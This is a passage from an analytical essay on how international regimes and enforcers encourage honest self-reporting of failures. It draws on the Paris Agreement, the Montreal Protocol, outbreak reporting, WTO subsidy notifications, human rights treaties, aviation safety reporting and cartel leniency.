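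It is unclear how much of this the committee achieved. The secretariat's legal director credited it with building momentum, and it sent letters and reminders to every late party. But the largest fall, between October 2025 and March 2026, coincided with the annual climate conference in Belém, when governments come under pressure to arrive with a plan. Much of the fall also came from a single plan, which the European Union submitted in November 2025 for itself and its 27 member states. That plan accounts for 28 of the 75 parties that submitted plans in those months. *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, shows the same effect in its totals, with 127 plans representing 154 parties.

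The replies to the committee's letters are better evidence of candour than the totals. Governments that replied explained why they were late, and the committee grouped their reasons in its annual report. Many cited a shortage of money or delays at the institutions meant to help them. Others said they lacked a working inventory system, data on particular sectors or staff who could model emissions. Several mentioned changes of government, slow approval procedures or armed conflict. *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner*, an article in the Swedish environmental publication Miljö & Utveckling, gives the example of Sudan, where civil war had halted the preparations.

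None of the reasons on the committee's list amounts to admitting that the government chose to delay the plan. The managerial school would expect this, and many of the explanations are surely true. But the committee has little means of telling the true ones from excuses, and it based its response to each government on what that government had written.

The offer of help had mixed results. Four governments met the committee by video in October 2025. Some said they had received support, while others said it had not been enough. One of the four had submitted its plan by March 2026. A fifth government had asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend.

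### Naming the parties that did not reply

In October 2025 the committee noted that more than 45 parties had sent it no information about their cases. In March 2026 there were still 28, so the committee decided to write to each individually. Its members also discussed naming those that had neither filed the missing documents nor replied by July, but they could not agree and postponed the decision. By July the number had fallen to 12. Members again disagreed about naming them, and the committee invited the 12 to a consultation in September, after which it would decide whether to name them in the annual report.

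The committee named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays an article by the specialist outlet Climate Home News. A note to the 2026 annual report lists them and explains that the committee wanted to encourage them to engage. The committee also acknowledged that delays might reflect national capacities and circumstances, and invited the three countries to a meeting in early 2027.

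Nine of the 12 either replied or filed a document in the weeks after July. The prospect of publicity may have helped, but the committee was also sending letters and invitations, and another climate conference was approaching. Since all 12 faced the same treatment, we can't separate these causes.

The committee's naming of three countries gave the public little new information about who was late. The registry of climate plans is open to anyone, and before the September meeting Miljö & Utveckling had already listed Egypt, Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines among the countries without a new plan. According to UA.News, Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina still had no new plan when the committee published the names, but they were not among the three. Unlike them, the countries the committee named had ignored its letters.

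This resembles a mild form of leniency. A government that misses the deadline and explains itself stays off the list, while one that says nothing risks publicity. The committee, which describes itself as non-punitive, has thus attached a small consequence to silence but none to the missed deadline itself. This works because the committee can see from the registry which parties to write to. It has no comparable way to press a government whose shortfall it does not know about.

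### Punctual reports and honest reports

The committee's totals count submitted and missing documents. Everyone can see when a report is missing, so the chance of detection, p, is 1 even if the country doesn't admit the failure. The honest-disclosure argument concerns shortfalls that outsiders would not otherwise learn about, and the totals provide almost no evidence about those.

Suppose one country files its report on time but leaves half the methane from its gas fields out of the inventory. Another files a year late because its ministry spent the year measuring methane properly. The committee opens a case against the second country but has no automatic ground for opening one against the first. If every country did what the first did, no reports would be missing, but the inventories would be incomplete.

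Evidence on honesty would have to come from the content of the reports, and examination of that content has been slow. Expert teams had conducted 84 reviews by 10 July 2026, and 43 final review reports had reached the committee. Since October 2025 its members had been discussing how to recognise a "significant and persistent" inconsistency, but they had not agreed on criteria. Only 49 parties had been through peer questioning by July. The November draft gives 112 completed reviews and 80 parties questioned, but the second round of biennial reports was due at the end of December, before most parties had answered questions about the first. Even a complete set of reviews would mainly measure whether reports follow the guidelines, since reviewers are unlikely to find a source of emissions that a government has left out.

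Another difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. All parties to the Paris Agreement face the same non-punitive rule, so nobody can observe how the same governments would have reported under the threat of a fine. Comparing Paris with Kyoto does not solve this, because Kyoto's limits applied only to industrialised countries, most of which had well-staffed statistical offices, whereas Paris requires reports from nearly every state. If the average Paris report turned out to be less accurate, the change in membership alone could explain it.

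A better test may come in the early 2030s. Most first-round plans set targets for 2030, and each country will have to state in a later biennial report whether it reached its target. Governments that missed theirs will have to choose between admitting it and adjusting their figures or how they calculate them. If analysts can estimate emissions independently by then, they will be able to see how many of these governments admitted it, but they will still have no comparison group of governments that faced penalties.

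### Experiments on review and shaming

Experiments can supply the comparison group that the treaty lacks. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested a simplified version of the Paris approach in a game played for money. Group members could contribute towards avoiding a loss that would hit all of them. They proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, then decided how much to pay. Only some groups had a review stage, in which members assessed one another.

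Review raised groups' targets and members' pledges but had little effect on what members paid. If governments behave the same way, counting new climate plans will overstate the system's success, because plans are pledges. The comparison is limited, since the participants were individuals playing for modest sums, with no voters or ministries to answer to.

Participants in the game also could not lie about their contributions, because the experimenters recorded what each person paid. The game therefore tested how scrutiny affects conduct, but it did not test disclosure. An experiment closer to the honest-disclosure argument would let participants report their own contributions, check a few of the reports, and, in some groups but not others, fine participants caught lying.

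The Paris Agreement relies on public pressure in place of penalties. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) reports survey experiments on this pressure, using national samples of Americans. Respondents read about how far the United States had complied with the agreement, and a randomly chosen subset also read that foreign countries had criticised the United States. Foreign criticism increased support for compliance. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

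Criticism moved opinion more when the United States had partly complied than when it had done nothing or had complied fully. A government that had partly complied could also weaken the effect by answering its critics. The first finding is awkward for a government deciding what to disclose, because an honest account of half-finished efforts may bring it more pressure at home than doing nothing would.

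Shaming can therefore act as an informal penalty, at least in American public opinion, although a shift in opinion may well not change government policy. As the enforcement model implies, this penalty gives a government a reason to admit a failure only if critics are much harsher on a cover-up than on an admission. Tingley and Tomz did not test whether critics are harsher. They told their respondents what the United States had done, but did not compare a government that had admitted its shortfall with one that others had caught.

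## What other regimes attach to a report: aid, trade losses, immunity or criticism

Admitting a shortfall under the Paris Agreement has almost no consequences, so the agreement's record cannot show how governments behave when an admission brings them money or reduces their trade. Other systems have attached both consequences to admissions for decades.

| System | What may follow an honest report | Formal penalty for staying silent |
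|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Aid, with conditions | Possible loss of aid or trading rights |
| International Health Regulations | Travel and trade barriers set up by other countries | None |
| World Trade Organization subsidy rules | Use of the information by trade rivals | None |
| UN human rights treaties | Public criticism | None |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Waiver of the penalty | The usual penalty |

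### Aid under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that cannot meet its obligations "despite its best bona fide efforts" may write to the ozone secretariat to explain why. In *Compliance and Transition*, Werksman (1996) explains that an Implementation Committee of ten parties then examines the case and recommends a response, and the Meeting of the Parties decides. The possible responses are assistance, a formal caution, and suspension of rights under the protocol, including trading rights and access to funds. A party that reports its own failure may therefore be penalized as well as helped.

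The Montreal Protocol's first self-reports came from former communist countries. Industrialised countries had to stop using almost all CFCs and two related chemicals by 1 January 1996. Russia warned in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline, and in May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement giving the same warning. Russia wanted up to five more years, financial and technical help, and no new limits on its exports. It had planned to take this request straight to the Meeting of the Parties, but the Implementation Committee treated the statement as a self-referral.

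Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, concludes that none of the five countries acted entirely voluntarily. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, had set aside money to help them comply. It wanted the committee and the other parties to endorse the plans of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine before it approved more projects there.

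The five governments came forward at least seven months before the deadline, but they were admitting to a breach that had not yet happened. Russia was much slower to provide figures. Despite repeated requests, it had not given even rough estimates of its past production and consumption, and it supplied the full baseline data only when the committee would not approve its plan without them. Russia had volunteered the shortfall for which it could get aid, but it was outside observers who raised the issue of smuggling. Some maintained that Russia was already breaking the ban on halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and supplying an illegal trade, although Russia's own data showed it in compliance. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount that the EU allowed its own firms to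 make.

In the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Decision VII/18*, the parties responded by recommending aid for Russia, but they required annual reports on its progress and its trade in the chemicals, and made payment depend on Russia settling any questions with the committee. They also allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided that Russia prevented resale elsewhere. This implied a ban on sales to other industrialised countries and left sales to developing countries unclear. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting adopted the decision anyway. Russia therefore faced a trade restriction after reporting itself, although Werksman expected the GEF's money to outweigh the lost trade. In UNEP's *Decision VII/17*, the parties similarly noted that Belarus had complied in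 1995 but might not do so in 1996.

Russia's first GEF grant was $8.6 million to replace CFCs with other propellants. Later payments depended on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. A later decision on the UNEP website states that Russia was in breach in 1996 and would probably be in breach again in 1997. Foreign donors then offered to compensate Russian producers for closing their factories. The environmental news site edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* describes a World Bank initiative that supplemented $10 million from the GEF. UNEP's executive director said the initiative would eliminate half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after taking roughly the five extra years it had requested.

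Aid also helped with the protocol's early problem of missing data. Victor found that grants for collecting data influenced developing countries much more than the committee did. Every developing country with a long-standing aid programme eventually reported its baseline data. The committee questioned 16 parties that had persistently failed to report. Half of them brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting, and four did not cooperate. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding, its data arrived almost immediately.

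This supports the claim that governments report more when a report brings them something they want. But the Russian and Mauritanian cases also involved the threat of losing money, and Victor argues that this "hard" edge makes the committee's cooperative approach work better. Nearly all the committee's work on data concerned missing figures, and it had paid little attention to whether the figures it received were true.

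### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

All parties had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, except for a few permitted uses, and they reported close to zero production of CFC-11, which had been widely used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues published measurements showing that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. The most likely explanation was new production that no government had reported.

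The researchers could tell that at least some of the increase came from eastern Asia. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam companies, and many told it that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

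It is not clear how much the Chinese government knew. The producers were breaking Chinese law and had reason to hide from inspectors, so this may be another case of a government unaware of its own failure to comply. China had also received large grants from the protocol's Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories. This aid may have discouraged officials from disclosing renewed production, because they would have had to explain what the money had achieved.

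China increased its inspections after the discovery, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen sharply. The self-reporting procedure did not help reveal the problem, which lasted about five years before scientists published their findings. Their discovery depended on luck, because the monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of the world have no stations close enough to locate a source in this way.

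### Outbreaks and the closing of borders

A government that reports a disease outbreak can expect to lose money. Under the International Health Regulations (2005), a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute an international emergency. The regulations set no penalty for reporting late or for having an outbreak, but other countries may stop flights, refuse visas or ban meat from the reporting country.

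Worsnop (2019), in *Provoking Barriers*, describes this as a commitment problem. Other governments cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive measures once an outbreak is public, so the government that discovers it has a reason to keep quiet. She adds that many of these trade and travel barriers do little to stop the spread of disease.

She also compiled a dataset on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and used it to examine whether delays occur because governments lack the laboratories and staff to detect outbreaks or because they detect them and say nothing. She found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delay, and concluded that paying for better surveillance may not be enough unless states also lose less by reporting. Such a dataset can include only outbreaks that eventually became known, so it could miss the most successful concealment.

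WHO advice has not restrained other governments much. According to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, Rhymer and Speare found that over 30 per cent of governments violated the WHO's travel recommendations during the Ebola outbreak. When the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against any travel or trade restriction. Over the following months, 194 countries adopted cross-border measures, according to *Global coordination on cross-border travel and trade measures crucial to COVID-19 response*. Some of these measures may have been justified, which makes the commitment problem harder, because a government cannot sensibly promise to keep its borders open to a disease it knows nothing about.

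The other way to encourage reports is to make it less useful for a state to stay silent. In early 2003, messages from people in Guangdong, China, and reports on ProMED-mail, a private service that circulates news of outbreaks, led the WHO to question the Chinese government. China then acknowledged the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The revised regulations allow the WHO to publish information about an outbreak without waiting for the state to confirm it. Ge (2022) finds that states that might have been reluctant to disclose outbreaks before this reform now disclose them more often. These states can expect the same travel and trade restrictions if the WHO exposes the outbreak instead.

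The spread of mobile phones and internet access in the same years also made outbreaks harder to hide, so the legal change may not explain all of the improvement. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares 322 reports of bird flu and swine flu from 2003 to mid-2009. ProMED-mail carried the news about four days before the WHO on average, and in one case 54 days before. Officials must have spent some of that time checking the facts, so the gap doesn't measure concealment alone.

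In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006), Laxminarayan and Malani model how governments decide whether to look for outbreaks and report them. They consider aid for controlling an outbreak, and also "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. Such sanctions can, in principle, make reporting more attractive. As an invented example, suppose that a country would lose 50 to trade barriers if it reported an outbreak, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of exposure if it stays silent. Silence costs it 15 on average, so it would need aid of at least 35 to report. If suspicion alone costs it 30 even when the outbreak stays hidden, the average cost of silence rises to 36 and aid of 14 is enough. The drawback is that countries with no outbreak would suffer from the suspicion too.

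Reports have continued to arrive late under the revised regulations. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* notes that local delays in reporting COVID-19 held up the international response by several weeks.

### South Africa's report of Omicron

South Africa followed the regulations when it detected the Omicron variant of COVID-19. The earliest confirmed sample dated from 9 November 2021. South African scientists noticed an unusual pattern in test results, sequenced the virus and shared the genetic data. The government reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November and announced the finding the next day. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening, and the European Union and the United States adopted restrictions within days.

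The South African foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genomic sequencing. Dutch health authorities later found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before the South African report. The British and American bans did not cover the Netherlands. South Africa therefore bore losses because it had found and reported the variant, not simply because the variant was there. Britain lifted its restrictions on the region in mid-December, and the United States followed at the end of the month, but by then the bans had disrupted the start of the southern summer tourist season.

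Omicron also shows that states sometimes report what others may punish. South Africa had lost flights when it reported an earlier variant in December 2020, so its officials had good reason to expect the same treatment when they reported Omicron. One likely reason they reported it anyway is that they could not have kept it secret for long. University and private laboratories had discovered the variant, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were sequencing it that same week. Many of the scientists probably also thought they had a duty to publish. A government with fewer independent laboratories could have stayed silent more easily, and its officials could have learned from the bans that silence would save them money.

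### Subsidies that members do not notify

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) face a similar problem when they report subsidies. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures requires them to notify one another, normally every two years, of subsidies that benefit particular firms or industries, and to state each one's purpose, amount and duration. Under Article 25.7, notification "does not prejudge" a measure's legal status, effects or nature, so a government that lists a programme has not admitted to breaking any rule.

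The protection in Article 25.7 doesn't stop rivals from using a notification to decide which programmes to investigate. If subsidised imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country can investigate and impose countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs that offset the subsidy. It can also bring a legal complaint. A government may therefore avoid duties or a complaint by leaving a programme out of its notification, and the agreement sets no fine for the omission.

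Many WTO members do not notify their subsidies at all. ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) reports the count that the chair of the subsidies committee presented on 30 April 2026. By then, 100 of the WTO's 166 members had not submitted their 2025 notifications, 78 had not submitted those for 2023, and 80, nearly half, had not submitted those for 2021. The number missing for 2021 is no lower than the number for 2023, which suggests that most of these members are not merely slow.

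Lack of capacity probably explains some of the gaps, and the WTO secretariat offers technical help to members that struggle to report. Yet the committee reviewed 2025 notifications from Burkina Faso, Comoros and Haiti, as well as China, the European Union and the United States. A poor country with few subsidies may have little to list, while a large economy has to gather information from many ministries and regional governments. The count therefore doesn't reliably measure capacity or honesty, and like the Paris totals, it covers only missing documents.

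If a government does not notify a subsidy after another member has raised the matter, the other member can bring it to the committee's attention. The United States used this rule in 2011 to list about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones that it said the two governments had not reported. Preparing such a list takes a lot of research into foreign laws and budgets, so few members can do it often.

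When a government reports an outbreak or a subsidy, the international body can keep its promise that the report itself will bring no penalty, but it cannot stop airlines, importers or rival governments from acting on what they learn. The private cost of reporting, k in the confession inequality, therefore remains, and the aid available is small by comparison. The WTO secretariat can help an official complete a form, for example, but this does not compensate a steel industry for a new tariff.

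### Criticism from human rights committees

Governments that report under UN human rights treaties face criticism, usually without any trade loss or promise of money. The Convention Against Torture requires a first report within a year and another every four years, though many governments file late. A committee of independent experts reads the report, questions the government's delegates in public and publishes its concerns and recommendations. Campaign groups can send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports, so its members can ask about events the government left out.

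Creamer and Simmons, who found that this process reduced torture, also compiled data on which states submitted reports to the torture committee, how good the reports were and how far they responded to what the committee had asked. Governments were more likely to report if they had strong institutions and a commitment to human rights, and if neighbouring countries reported. Democracies, especially new ones, tended to submit better reports.

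Several explanations fit the result for democracies. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians may already have exposed the abuses, so a government gains little by omitting them. New democracies can also describe the previous regime's abuses with little harm to themselves, and may want to show that they have broken with it. If so, the governments with the most to hide would write the least informative reports.

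Scores of this kind can reflect whether a report contains figures, acknowledges specific problems or answers the committee's earlier criticisms. Researchers can't score an omission unless they have another account to compare with the report. A government might describe overcrowded prisons at length, because visitors can see them, and its report would look candid even if it never mentioned a secret detention centre. A high score is therefore good evidence that a government admitted some of its failures, but weak evidence of what proportion it admitted.

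Comparing government reports with shadow reports is a partial remedy. Where campaign groups can work freely, researchers could list the abuses those groups documented and check how many appear in the government's report. The method would work worst where the government has silenced such groups, and the remaining sources may overlook the same abuses as the government.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

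The US Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report by keeping their names secret and waiving penalties. It followed a crash in December 1974, when a Trans World Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on the plane. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach Trans World.

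The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over receiving the reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened on a form and sends it to NASA. Analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information from the report and send the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to them as proof of filing. The FAA receives the safety lessons but cannot normally use the report to take action against the reporter.

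The FAA may still learn of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. In that case it can make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
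- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Excluding deliberate acts from immunity preserves deterrence. If filing a report cancelled the penalty, a pilot could plan to fly through restricted airspace and report it afterwards. Immunity cannot encourage mistakes in quite the same way, although it might make some pilots a little less careful. Immunity for accidents would produce little new information, because investigators usually hear about them anyway. Investigators also need to know who was involved, so NASA passes reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with names attached.

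This is an amnesty, because a pilot who makes the same mistake and stays silent can lose his licence for a time. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to file, particularly when they suspect a controller has noticed the error, and some probably file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. NASA has received about 100,000 reports a year in recent years. It warns that the reports do not show how common each type of incident is, because people choose whether to file them.

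In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers, with immunity for those who reported promptly and penalties for those who did not report. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service, recorded a rise from about 15 reports in the year before to more than 900 in the year after. A sudden decline in safety is unlikely to explain so large an increase. But Denmark introduced the immunity, confidentiality and duty to report together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

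Treaty bodies would struggle to offer states the same protection. NASA can remove a pilot's name because the lesson, such as a confusing runway sign, is just as useful without it. An outbreak report is of little use unless other countries know where the outbreak is, and a committee cannot pay to close a factory without knowing which country it is in. Confidential reporting could still help states share technical mistakes that others might repeat. Pilots also have a personal interest in safe skies, and admitting a wrong turn doesn't require them to give up anything they wanted to keep.

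## How cartel leniency produces confessions

A firm in a price-fixing cartel gives up more by confessing than a pilot who took a wrong turn, because confessing ends the profits it earns while the cartel stays secret. Firms confess anyway, and Scott Hammond, a US Justice Department official, claimed in 2000 that leniency had exposed more international cartels over the previous five years than search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) quotes his claim and adds that later research has put it in perspective.

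### From secret agreement to immunity

A cartel begins when competing firms secretly agree to stop competing. Their sales managers might set a common price and divide up the customers, so that each buyer gets one serious quotation and several that are deliberately too high. The buyers see high prices but can't easily tell collusion from rising costs. Most of the proof is in the firms' own emails and notes and in their employees' memories.

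American courts can fine a company up to $100 million for joining a cartel, or up to twice the cartel's gains or twice its victims' losses if either is more, and can send a manager to prison for up to ten years. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover but cannot imprison anyone. Customers who overpaid can also sue for damages.

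A firm that wants leniency usually has its lawyer telephone the authority and ask for a marker. The marker holds the firm's place ahead of the other cartel members while it searches its files and questions its staff, often for about 30 days. The firm then hands over what it has found. If nobody applied earlier and the evidence is good enough, the authority grants the firm immunity, provided it stops taking part in the cartel, admits what it did and cooperates until the case is over. In the United States, the firm must also do its best to compensate the victims.

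Cartel members that do not receive immunity pay fines. The European Commission reduces the fines of later applicants who add useful evidence, but by no more than half, while the US programme gives immunity only to the first applicant. In a European case about car starter batteries, the firm that received immunity avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*.

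### What changed in 1993

The United States has had a leniency policy since 1978, but for its first 15 years only about one firm a year applied. The Justice Department rewrote the policy in August 1993.

| Situation | 1978 policy | 1993 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reports before an investigation | Prosecutors could grant immunity but did not have to | Automatic for the first firm that meets the conditions |
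| Firm reports after an investigation has begun | No immunity | Possible if prosecutors cannot yet prove the case |
| Employees who admit their part and cooperate | No assurance | Immunity along with the firm when it qualifies automatically |

Applications rose to more than one a month. The department also won much larger fines during the 1990s, which gave firms another reason to apply, so we can't credit the whole increase to the new rules.

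A firm that could be ruined by confessing will want to know the outcome in advance, but the old policy left the outcome to prosecutors. European experience also suggests that certainty matters. The Commission's first programme, in 1996, reduced fines by 75 to 100 per cent for a firm that reported before an investigation. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996, but Brenner found no evidence that the Commission detected more cartels.

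In February 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to come forward before an investigation. Zhou (2016) reports in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* that under the old programme, the Commission had received an application before it began investigating in 24 per cent of detected cartels, and that this proportion nearly tripled under the new programme.

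### The race between members

Suppose two firms run a cartel that will earn each of them another 40 if it survives. The full fine is 100. The authority has a 20 per cent chance of uncovering the cartel on its own, and it gives immunity to the first firm that confesses. If both firms confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what each firm can expect to lose in fines and future profits, with firm A's loss first.

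| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays silent** | 28, 28 | 140, 40 |
| **Firm A confesses** | 40, 140 | 90, 90 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A should stay silent too, because it would lose 28 rather than 40. If A expects B to confess, A should confess, because it would lose 90 rather than 140. The offer of immunity therefore doesn't break up a cartel whose members trust each other.

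But the trust has to be strong, because with these figures A does better to confess once it puts the chance of B confessing above about 19 per cent. B can make the same calculation, so A also has to consider how far B trusts A. If the authority's own chance of uncovering the cartel exceeds about 29 per cent, each firm does better to confess whatever it expects the other to do.

Restricting immunity to the first firm that confesses gives each firm a reason to confess quickly. If every firm that confessed got immunity, a firm could wait to see whether its partner confessed and lose nothing by waiting. The restriction also lets the authority collect a fine from the other firm. Economists disagree about whether the restriction is always wise. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, report that it makes leniency less effective in their model. Later models reviewed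 by Hinloopen and colleagues support the restriction because it gives each member the greatest temptation to betray the others.

Zhou's data on 127 cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014 suggest that firms seek leniency more slowly than the rush to the authority's door that officials and lawyers like to describe. Within a cartel, successive applications came 32 weeks apart on average, although the median was only 16 weeks. Firms filed 184 of the 338 applications (54 per cent) after an investigation had begun. Zhou notes that another group of economists puts the share in the United States at 80 to 90 per cent. Cartels that the Commission discovered had lasted nearly eight years on average, so many firms had trusted their partners for a long time while leniency was available.

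An investigation in another market often ended that trust. Many firms belonged to several cartels, and when the Commission raided one, members of the others started to apply for leniency. Among cartels that shared members, 44 per cent of applications came within six months of a raid on a separate cartel. Zhou's statistical analysis supports this link after allowing for the state of the economy and changes in the rules. A firm can infer from a raid in one market that investigators may soon find its other cartels, and that its partners there have probably realised this too.

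### How leniency can make cartels cheaper to join

Leniency also reduces the penalty for getting caught, and firms can take this into account before they form a cartel. In Motta and Polo's model, the authority first picks industries to review and then tries to prove collusion. The firms know the policy and agree in advance how to respond to a review. One plan is for all of them to confess, pay the reduced fine, compete until the authority moves on, and then restart the cartel.

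In an invented example, each member of a cartel earns 10 a year, compared with nothing under competition. A member could earn 20 in one year by undercutting the others, but that would end the cartel. The full fine is 30, money next year is worth 0.9 of the same sum now, and the authority proves every case it opens. Motta and Polo's equations imply that, without leniency, firms will form a cartel only if the chance of a review is below about 42 per cent. If every member that confesses during a review goes free, they will form one whenever that chance is below 80 per cent. When the chance is between those two figures, leniency creates cartels that the full fine would have prevented.

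Motta and Polo still favour leniency for an authority with limited resources. Such an authority cannot review enough industries to stop cartels from forming, so it loses little deterrence by forgiving those that confess. Leniency lets it interrupt more cartels and spend less time on each case, which frees its staff to open others. In their model, when leniency is worth offering, the best reduced fine is zero. But if the authority is so short of staff that it can hardly ever prove a case, no firm confesses.

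They also adjust Kaplow and Shavell's rule, r ≤ ps, for violations that are still under way. A cartel member that confesses loses the future profit, V, for certain, whereas a silent one loses it only if the authority proves the case. If we leave out the delays in Motta and Polo's model, their condition becomes

r ≤ ps − (1 − p)V

For a firm in the two-firm table whose partner will stay silent, the right-hand side is 20 − 32, or −12, so even full immunity would not induce it to confess. The authority would have to pay it at least 12. Motta and Polo think it is generally politically impossible to reward firms for having colluded. The payment is unnecessary if the firm fears that its partner will confess.

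Some evidence suggests that firms learn to exploit leniency. FREE Policy Briefs reports that 89 of the 510 cartel members fined by the Commission between 1998 and 2014 were multiple offenders. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, Marvão, the economist who counted them, also found that repeat offenders received larger fine reductions. This could mean that experienced firms plan to confess if the need arises, or that they have better lawyers or have gathered more useful evidence about several cartels at once.

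### Separate leniency for firms and for their employees

Managers who attended cartel meetings can go to prison, which a firm cannot, so their interests can differ from their employer's. In 1994 the US Justice Department added a policy that lets an individual apply for immunity alone, before the firm has done so. A sales manager who fears prison may report a cartel that the board would prefer to continue. The board therefore has to consider the risk that its own staff, as well as its partners, will report the cartel, and keeping staff quiet may cost it money.

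Most programmes give firms and employees much less reason to race each other to confess. Angelucci and Han observe that American and European schemes often protect the employees of a firm that confesses. Schemes for employees who come forward alone are rare, and have no systematic way of dealing with the employer. In an extension of Angelucci and Han's model of confessing employees, when a firm reports an employee, the authority does better to reduce the firm's penalty only partly and punish the employee in full. Employees would then have to fear that their own employer might report them.

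That advice may suit a factory worker who ignores safety rules better than it suits a cartel. Prosecutors need the managers who fixed the prices to testify against the other firms, and managers facing prison would try to stop their company from confessing. The 1993 policy removed that obstacle by protecting the managers. The drawback is that an executive whose firm confesses first may escape personal punishment for a crime that earned him a bonus.

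Iwasaki's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* models a related problem in crimes such as foreign bribery and securities fraud. Prosecutors often struggle to convict senior executives, but a fine on the company reduces the value of the executives' shares. A moderate reduction in the company's fine encourages the board to look for crimes and report them, which makes executives more cautious. If the reduction is too large, the shares lose little value and executives have less to fear. As the reduction grows, crime in the model therefore falls at first and then rises.

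### Evidence from American cartel cases

Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so a rise in discoveries could mean either that the authority is finding a larger share of cartels or that there are more to find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore looked at the timing of discoveries. If a new policy makes detection more likely, the number of discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters firms from forming cartels, the number should later fall below its old level, because fewer cartels are left to discover.

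Miller applied this test to every cartel indictment and similar charge that the Justice Department issued in a 20-year period spanning the 1993 reform. Discoveries rose and then fell below their earlier level, as he had predicted. His estimates imply that after the reform the rate of cartel formation fell by about 59 per cent and the rate of detection rose by about 62 per cent.

These figures depend on the model. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. Firms might have stopped keeping written records, for example, or admitted only partners they knew well. The courts also imposed larger fines in the same period, and the new policy applied nationwide, so researchers had no control group. European researchers have a similar problem because the Commission's reforms applied to the whole EU at once.

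### Cartels in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researchers can see every agreement. Participants, usually students, act as firms and earn money according to their profits. The researchers randomly assign groups to a market with ordinary fines or to one that also offers leniency. Hinloopen and colleagues have compiled the results of these experiments.

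In an experiment that Hinloopen and Soetevent published in 2008, three sellers offered identical products. An unreported cartel faced a 15 per cent chance of detection. Under leniency, the first seller to confess paid nothing, the second paid half the fine and the third paid all of it. Groups with leniency formed significantly fewer cartels and charged significantly lower prices than groups with ordinary fines.

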